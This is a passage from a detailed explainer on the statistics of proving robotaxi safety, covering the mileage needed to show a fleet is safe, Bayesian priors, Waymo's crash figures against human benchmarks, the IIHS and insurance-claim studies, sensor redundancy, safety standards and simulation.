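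A difference that large is hard to imagine on the streets where Waymo collected the data, but easier to imagine on freeways, where a mistake that causes minor damage in town can kill. An ADS could also have a rare fault of its own, such as failing to detect a person lying in the road, that adds few injuries, all of them severe. Injuries are good evidence about deaths if the speeds and types of crash stay similar.

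Disengagements are more common still, but they are weaker evidence of safety. Companies log one during supervised testing whenever the system or the safety driver ends automated driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why a falling rate is a poor measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and drivers also miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely, so the rate can fall partly because they miss more dangers.

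Another part of the objection concerns the 11 billion miles, a figure for a fleet only 20% safer than humans. A bigger improvement takes far less driving to show. A fleet 80% safer would have an 87% chance of being shown to be no worse than human drivers within 578 million miles, and one 95% safer would have an 86% chance within 275 million. Regulators could also settle for showing that a fleet is not much worse than human drivers, an option that Kalra and Paddock mention. If they allowed a rate up to 20% above the human one, a fleet 20% safer than humans would need about 2.8 billion miles to pass instead of 11 billion.

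Critics add that a company can correct a fault in every car at once, or take the whole fleet off the road, so it can limit the harm while it gathers evidence. That is a reason to permit a trial on less evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as they learn.

The RAND paper therefore overstates how many miles are needed to show that a fleet is safe when it is far safer than human drivers, especially to readers who remember only the estimates in the billions. Its main conclusion, that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before the public used them, still holds for deaths. Waymo's rider-only driving exposed other road users to whatever risk the cars posed while the evidence accumulated.

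### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant risk per mile, but 3/n is still a valid limit on the average risk over the miles driven even if, for example, night miles are five times as dangerous as day miles. That average may not hold for a different mix of roads, however. A hypothetical fleet has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on easy roads and 6 on hard ones. If 90% of its driving is on easy roads, its average is 1.05, slightly better than the human rate. If the company expands until half the driving is on hard roads, the average rises to 3.25, even though the cars haven't changed.

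New software has a similar effect. Waymo pools its rider-only miles across software releases because splitting them up would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. If only the latest 70 million miles came from the current release, and they included no deaths, they would give an upper limit of 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, four times the human rate. To rely on the full 271.3 million, Waymo has to show by other means that the current release is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

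A bad release could also go unnoticed for a long time. One that was three times as deadly as human drivers would have about an even chance of completing its first 20 million miles without killing anyone. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run of better releases doesn't guarantee that the latest one is better, and that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a worse release until something goes wrong.

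Of the formula's assumptions, independence is the one driverless fleets are least likely to meet. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but thousands of robotaxis run the same software and may rely on the same network, as the stopped cars in Wuhan did. If a fleet averaged 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but shared faults caused those deaths five at a time, it would have a fatal incident about once every 460 million miles. Its chance of driving 275 million miles without a death would be 55%, not the 5% the formula gives. For the same assurance, it would have to drive five times as far without a death, almost 1.4 billion miles.

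### Adding what engineers already know

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers learn about a car before it first drives alone, when they run simulations and check its emergency systems. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The engineers first state how probable they think various crash rates are, which is called the prior belief, and then update those probabilities using the driving record.

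The difficulty is that a full prior gives a probability to every possible rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. When a fleet has had no deaths or very few, the invented details can decide the result. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars. It asks engineers to justify only two things:

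- a probability that the cars already meet a stated safety goal
- a floor, meaning a death rate that no car could beat because, for example, tyres sometimes burst

Many detailed priors fit those two statements. The method reports the lowest confidence in the cars that any of them would leave after the test.

In the paper's main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineers are 90% sure that they have met it. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the cars are at least as safe as humans start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, an increase by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^(dn), where d is the gap between the human rate and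 the goal, 1.079 deaths per 100 million miles. Solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

Nearly all of the reduction in miles comes from the engineers being 90% sure at the start. If they were only 10% sure, they would need 476 million clean miles, more than RAND requires. By the same formula, they would need 273 million if they were 50% sure. At 95% they would need none, because they would already be confident enough before they started. Changing the goal from a car 100 times safer than humans to one 20 times safer matters less, raising the 69 million only to 72 million.

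The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest building cars with a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, that can stop the vehicle. Engineers could check it with conventional methods, then look up how many similar systems, checked in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. But such a system offers no protection when stopping is itself the danger, as in Wuhan. The 2019 paper calls the problem of supporting such strong beliefs unsolved. Until someone solves it, the 69 million figure illustrates how much good evidence would help, but no company can claim it as a target.

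A single fatal crash greatly increases the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that blames such a crash on bad luck and asks to keep testing. With one death, their formula requires about 1.56 billion miles in total to restore 95% confidence that the cars match human drivers, 22 times as many as before. RAND's approach would require 435 million. Zhao's formula requires so many because the least favourable prior now puts the engineers' 90% at the floor, where a fatal crash is almost impossible. The crash therefore counts heavily against their belief.

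Much of that severity comes from the choice of floor. The paper uses one death per quadrillion miles. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so at that rate the country would have one road death about every three centuries. With a less extreme floor of one death per 100 billion miles, the 1.56 billion falls to about 710 million. A regulator using the method would have to examine the floor as closely as the 90%.

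The method can also apply evidence from one city or software release to the next. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 69 million clean miles in one city and calculate how many more it needs in a second city to support the same claim there. The fleet needs 19 million more if the engineers are 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for their cars, and 170 million if they are 80% sure. The larger figure is more than the first city required because the original 90% belief was about the first city and does not automatically apply to the second.

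### When software is too dependable to test

Aviation engineers faced this limit long before robotaxis existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing one failure would therefore take an average of over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

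They also tested the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the falling failure rate forward. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before it was reliable enough. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) likewise concluded that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in such systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that extreme reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

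Driving is an easier case because the human standard is much lower. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours. Butler and Finelli set the threshold for what they called ultrareliability at one failure in 10 million hours, so testing can only just show that a car matches human drivers, and can't show that it is three times as safe. A fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death to prove the hundredfold improvement in Zhao's example by mileage alone.

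A system can be that safe without anyone being able to prove it by testing. In a talk on these limits, Strigini (2025) pointed out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe even though it depends on systems that can't be proved this safe by testing. He recalled Bev Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights into a fact about its aircraft. He said that writing out the argument formally can show that a claim is outlandish and that a more modest one might be provable with evidence not yet collected. Counting miles could support a claim that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers, but a claim that they are a hundred times safer would have to rest mostly on other evidence.

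## What the crash record shows so far

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes both its driverless mileage by city and a list of crashes that outsiders can check against federal reports. Nearly everything known about driverless cars' crash rates is therefore about Waymo's cars.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas, fewer than half of those it serves. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) dates the announcement to late September, and Waymo had released nothing newer by early December. The company reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, a category that includes deaths, 82% fewer injury crashes, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

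The first percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94.8%, which works out at three crashes against about 58 expected of human drivers. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which means a reduction of between 85% and 99%. In its announcement, Waymo also describes the result as 20 times fewer serious crashes, but the same interval runs from about 7 to about 90 times fewer.

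The reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers rose from 92% in Waymo's December 2025 data to 94% in March and 95% in June. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the March figure. The rise doesn't show that the cars improved. Between March and June, the count of serious crashes seems to have stayed at three while the number expected of human drivers rose from 48 to 58, and three months without another serious crash could easily be luck.

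The next table shows the results by city. The serious-crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and mileages, and the expected counts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes: Waymo / expected of humans | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 / 10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
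| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 / 33 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 / 10 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 / 4 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 / 2 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 3 / 58 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Atlanta is weak evidence, since human drivers would also have had none over that distance about one time in seven. The injury figures are much firmer, with 183 Waymo crashes against roughly 1,024 expected from human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar across cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The difference between a 65% reduction in one city and a 90% reduction in another therefore comes mostly from the human benchmark.

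The reduction also varies a lot by type of crash:

| Injury crashes, all areas | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Collision set off by an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% |
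| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's cars have almost eliminated the crashes that a driver can prevent by obeying signals, staying on the road and watching for pedestrians. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

These counts include minor injuries. A Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, and the child reported only minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major American transport accidents, opened an inquiry.

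### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and official traffic counts for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own cars have driven too little for a comparison. It then makes two adjustments.

The first correction to the human benchmark accounts for crashes not reported to police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If so, police records include only 68% of them, and the true number is 1.47 times the recorded one (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities.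 Waymo doesn't correct for unreported serious crashes or airbag crashes, so any missing from police records make human drivers look a little safer than they are.

The second adjustment is for where the cars drive. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8, because human drivers with the same mix of streets would crash that often. If the fleet has one injury crash per million miles, this adjustment raises its estimated reduction from 64% to 79%. The correction is fair in principle, but it can change the result as much as the reporting correction does.

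Data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads since 2021. A crash with any alleged injury counts as an injury crash. To identify serious-injury crashes, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. When it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash "unknown".

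That rule may already have affected the total. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's figures include only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, and a motorcyclist's death there in September 2025 would account for it. So the Scottsdale crash is probably missing, either because police recorded a lesser injury or because their report hadn't arrived. Adding it would lower the overall reduction from 95% to 93%.

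On June 16, 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order, which had required companies to report contact that caused any damage. They can now leave out an injury-free crash with damage of $1,000 or less, unless their car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. Waymo (2025) explains in its data notes that it stopped comparing its total number of crashes with human drivers' because no human data follow such a lopsided rule. The change does not affect Waymo's injury, airbag and serious-crash figures, but the number of raw reports per mile should fall after June 2025 even if the cars crash just as often.

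### The insurance institute's own count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, addressed the reporting problem without a correction factor. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the reports that all companies had filed under the order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as a tap from a parking gate, and two that were described in too little detail to judge, which left 736 incidents.

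The researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known name. At least two of the three had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. Only 159 incidents met this test, and 64 of them involved Waymos with nobody at the wheel. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 incidents per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

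Fourteen of the 64 crashes injured someone, a rate per mile 81% lower than that of human drivers. It is unknown whether another seven crashes injured anyone, but even if they all did, the rate would still be about 72% lower.

The researchers could check these subjective judgements against police involvement. Police were involved in 16% of the incidents coded as not worth reporting, 42% of those coded as maybe and 68% of those coded as reportable. The coding therefore tracked what really happened, though the researchers probably counted some Waymo crashes that never reached a police file. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, since it uses the company's own mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a guide to such comparisons with Waymo researchers. But they decided themselves which crashes to count.

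The study also found no evidence for the common suspicion that Waymos brake so oddly that other drivers run into them. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though chance could explain that smaller difference.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, by 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This result is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. By June 2026, its cars had driven 38 times as far there, and the company's own comparison shows 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

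### Two answers for San Francisco

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction in the crash rate, while Waymo reports 90%. Much of the gap arises because the 35% covers all crashes that a person would report to police, while the 90% covers only those with injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a 76% reduction, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

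The 35% reduction is also probably too low. Waymo points out that California's police records systematically miss crashes without injuries, and the IIHS numbers are consistent with this. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area but 41% in Austin, although California and Texas have the same $1,000 threshold for reporting damage. If San Francisco's records had the same proportion of injury crashes as Austin's, the human rate there would be about 3.1 instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would be about 50%.

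The remaining gap, between 76% and 90%, comes largely from the benchmarks. Waymo's human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. The 32% reporting correction accounts for a factor of 1.47. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 is presumably due to geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. Human drivers do crash more on such streets, but 3.6 is a large factor to accept without checking, and Waymo publishes the map data outside researchers would need to check it.

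Waymo's own broad count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 64% below the IIHS human rate with the reporting correction and 47% below it without, the combination least favorable to Waymo. By this measure, Waymo's cars are clearly safer than San Francisco's human drivers, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which streets count as comparable.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has worked with Waymo on a comparison that needs no police files. Its data are liability claims, in which somebody asks Waymo's insurer, or a human driver's, to pay for damage or injury. Over Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, claims for property damage were 76% less frequent than human drivers' and there were no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles and added a tougher benchmark, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo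 summarises the results:

| Human benchmark | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of 2018–2021 cars | 86% | 90% |

Claims should suffer less from underreporting, because people who want money have a good reason to file them. But a driver who runs into a stationary Waymo has little to claim from Waymo, so the studies largely leave out crashes that other people caused. They are therefore better evidence that Waymo is seldom liable for harm than that its cars seldom crash.

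### Does the comparison flatter Waymo?

Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We don't know" and criticised boosters and journalists for claiming otherwise. Sceptics have several specific complaints about the comparison with human drivers, and the data address some of them much better than others.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and newer cars crash less no matter who drives them. The second Swiss Re study suggests that this explains only a little of Waymo's lower claim rate. Its figures imply that people in newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general, and Waymo had far fewer claims than either group.

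Many Waymos are also empty, which biases injury comparisons in their favor because there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so empty seats can't explain why airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

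Quartz (2026) reports that analysts complain the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Excluding freeways from both the Waymo and human figures partly addresses this, but city streets also differ from one another. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. That suggests Waymos drove on slower streets, where crashes do less damage. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', so the cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the official traffic counts are annual averages. The data also provide no evidence about driving in snow, which hardly falls in any of the five areas.

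Another complaint is that the benchmark is the average driver rather than a careful one. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so their injury-crash rate can't be calculated, but it would have to be 82% below the average to match Waymo's. Even if it were half the average, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. The objection therefore matters more for newcomers that are only slightly safer than the average driver.

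All these rates also rely on mileage that Waymo supplies. For its injury rate to be no better than human drivers', Waymo would have to be overstating its miles by a factor of 5.6. That would be hard to conceal in California, where it files quarterly trip data with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million requested trips in the last quarter of 2025 and 7.1 collisions of any kind per 100,000 completed trips. Waymo supplies these filings too, so they are only a partial check.

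The crash record is weakest on harm from incidents in which nothing touches a Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 injury or airbag crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In one of the most dramatic, an SUV on a freeway tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's headline comparison would exclude this crash because it happened on a freeway. It would also exclude the same crash on a city street if nothing had touched the Waymo. The data also leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

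### Fatal crashes

At least three people have died in crashes involving Waymos with nobody at the wheel.

- **San Francisco, January 19, 2025.** An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when a speeding Tesla hit it from behind, according to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such cases. SegmentFault, a developers' site, describes a six-car pile-up that killed one person and a dog and injured five other people. It was the first fatal crash involving a car with no driver.
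- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A Waymo was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle ran into its rear left corner, and the rider fell into the road, as Waymo's federal filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes. A car in the next lane then struck the rider and drove off. Waymo put the gap between the two impacts at less than a second, Boing Boing (2025) reported.
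- **Dallas, August 7, 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian on Maple Avenue and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. Police said the Waymo was in the opposite lane, in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Waymo did not start the crash in any of these accounts. The first two crashes happened in areas and months that Waymo's figures cover, so they are probably two of its three serious crashes. With two fatal crashes, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is about twice the national rate, which is too high for deaths alone to show an improvement.

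Lists of driverless deaths often wrongly include two older cases. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, but it had a safety driver on board. In October 2023 a car run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, but she survived. Cruise stopped running cars without a human driver that month.

Waymo's next release may show its first serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles and Atlanta. On July 26 a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured, which counts under Waymo's rules. In September an SUV speeding on the wrong side of a Los Angeles road hit a Waymo head-on, and in October a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo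 that had stopped for the SUV. Waymo reported serious injuries in both crashes.

If Waymo kept up its second-quarter pace, it drove about 68 million miles in its five areas from July to October. Human drivers would have had about 14 serious crashes over that distance. Three such crashes would still be roughly 80% fewer. The final count could be higher if more cases emerge, or lower if police recorded some of the injuries as less serious.

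### Tesla and the other operators

Other American companies must also report their crashes, but no federal rule requires them to report their mileage. IIHS concluded that this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. For example, suppose Tesla's robotaxis had seven injury crashes, an invented number. If all of the 10 million "autonomous" miles Tesla has announced were driven with no human supervisor on board, the rate would be 0.7 per million miles, about the same as Waymo's. If only 2 million were, the rate would be 3.5, close to the benchmark for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates.

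Tesla's individual reports show some kinds of failure. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four new filings from the summer of 2026, one of which Tesla classified as a collision under a remote operator. If a person elsewhere was steering, the crash is much stronger evidence about the service than about the ADS. In September a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders alleged that they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Comparing the number of Tesla's reports with Waymo's would be misleading even if both companies' miles were known, because Tesla began robotaxi rides in June 2025 and nearly all of its reports fall under the relaxed rules, while Waymo filed hundreds under the old ones.

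The share of crashes that are serious can't replace a crash rate either. In the IIHS data, 35% of Cruise's incidents were serious enough to report to police, compared with 18% of Waymo's and 19% of Zoox's. Cruise's cars may have had more serious crashes, or Waymo's may have had more minor ones, and there is no way to tell which without Cruise's mileage. Zoox had only ten police-reportable crashes, and a human may have been supervising during some of them.

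The American crash-reporting order does not cover Chinese fleets. Baidu's roughly 150 million fully driverless miles would be enough for a good comparison of injury crashes, but the comparison would also need a list of crashes and a human benchmark for the same streets. For the United States, Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their miles every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising.

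## What component tests, simulation and safety cases can add

When a company first decides whether to let its car drive alone, the car has covered no rider-only miles. The company has to rely on component tests, simulations, supervised driving and a written argument that connects them. Zhao and colleagues calculated their figure of 69 million miles by assuming that engineers were already 90% sure their car was far safer than human drivers. That confidence would have to come from this earlier evidence.

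### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers know most about hardware. They look up the failure rate of each part and combine the rates in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as a loss of braking, back to the combinations of failed parts that would cause it. Adding a second, independent brake controller with the same 99.99% daily reliability to every car in Waymo's fleet would cut losses of braking from one every two days to one in about 61 years.

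The same multiplication is a reason to fit several kinds of sensor. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an object once in 10,000 times. If the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million times. But if 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors, such as thick fog, the joint misses rise to about one in a million. Engineers call misses with a shared cause common-cause failures. Here they account for 99% of the joint misses, so making either sensor's separate faults rarer would hardly help. In the brake example, a 1% shared cause would shorten the 61 years to about seven months.

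Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One of their simplified examples shows why redundancy is so attractive to a company that is short of test data. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect her. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), so that a clean record doesn't imply a perfect sensor. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss:

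p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about one failure in 91,000 encounters. Without testing the sensors separately, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters with no failure to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which 1,000 encounters can't establish. If a shared cause made all three sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the car would fail ten times as often as estimated, but the test would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ruling out joint failures more common than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 encounters, by the 3/n rule for road deaths. Werling and colleagues therefore model shared causes explicitly. For example, radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. Rain also shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and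 lengthens the car's stopping distance.

Measurements suggest that such overlaps are common. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. Within ten metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 2.9% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. These were research detectors, so the rates don't apply to a robotaxi, but the overlap shows that multiplying two miss rates can underestimate how often both detectors fail.

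Using several neural networks doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to recognise simple images, varying their data, designs and starting points. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60. If two networks with that correlation each failed once in 10,000 times, both would fail together about once in 17,000, so adding the second would prevent only 40% of the first's failures. Giving the networks different simulated sensors lowered the correlation more, but not enough to allow the full reduction in test data that independent errors would.

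*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) is more optimistic, arguing that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors". Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in a camera. This is a good reason to combine the two, but sensors also share mountings, clocks and software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that can affect camera, lidar and radar alike, such as vibration that shifts the sensors out of alignment and timing errors that make the computer combine readings from different moments. Some faults also make each other worse. For instance, a cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light.

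### What the standards cover

Carmakers have engineering standards for most of these problems, but each standard covers only part of the risk. The table shows how these standards apply to one hazard, a robotaxi that fails to brake for a stopped car.

| Standard | Main subject | A cause or gap it should bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | The brake controller loses power |
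| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing has malfunctioned | Radar and lidar both treat the stopped car as background |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning, including its data and tools | The training data contain few cars stopped at an angle |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of the whole ADS | Nobody has tested braking and perception together in rain |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | The company claims that radar would catch lidar's misses, without evidence |

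Under ISO 26262, engineers identify hazards, rate how serious and how controllable each one is, and assign an integrity level from A to D, which determines how strictly they must design and check the parts involved. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the software that counts the three sensors' votes has level B, so engineers must analyse the code automatically and run tests that exercise every line and branch.

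This works well for a voting program of a few hundred lines, but badly for learned perception. The standard assumes that engineers can specify correct behaviour and then fix every departure from it. Suppose the requirement is to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. No current perception system does this every time, so thorough testing will always find violations. A neural network also has no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can retrain it with more examples, but they can't be certain it will meet the requirement in a new combination of light, clothing and weather.

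Under ISO 26262, the specification is also assumed to be safe. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed does not count as a malfunction. In driver assistance, the human driver can handle many such gaps, so the standard causes fewer problems at Level 2.

ISO 21448 is meant to address these gaps. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. Engineers identify hazardous behaviour, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and search for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun. They then change the design or restrict its use, test it in known hazardous situations, and look for unknown ones. Monitoring continues after release.

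The standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason and may cause a rear-end collision. One acceptable limit is for false braking to be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by humans. If humans caused one every million kilometres (an invented figure), the system would have to drive about three million kilometres without a false stop to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. A company may base its limit on another rationale, such as positive risk balance, but must justify the choice.

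The same calculation again gives impractical mileages when applied to serious crashes at Level 3 or 4. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that about as much real-world test driving as for current Level 2 systems "seems appropriate" for Level 3. If so, most of the assurance has to come from sources other than test driving, and simulation is the obvious candidate.

### Making rare dangers common

Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles. At 25 mph, that is one crash in about a year and a half of non-stop driving. If a simulator copied traffic faithfully, nearly all the driving it simulated would therefore be uneventful.

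Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues have developed a way to concentrate on the dangerous moments without distorting the estimated crash rate. It uses importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent and then gives each one less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 100,000, and that the ADS crashes in one in ten of those cases. The true rate is one crash per million encounters. If the simulator makes one encounter in ten a dangerous cut-in, 1,000 encounters produce about 100 cut-ins and 10 crashes. Dangerous cut-ins are then 10,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimate is 10 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one per million, which matches the true rate.

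In general, if P(x) is the probability of a traffic situation in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate from n runs is:

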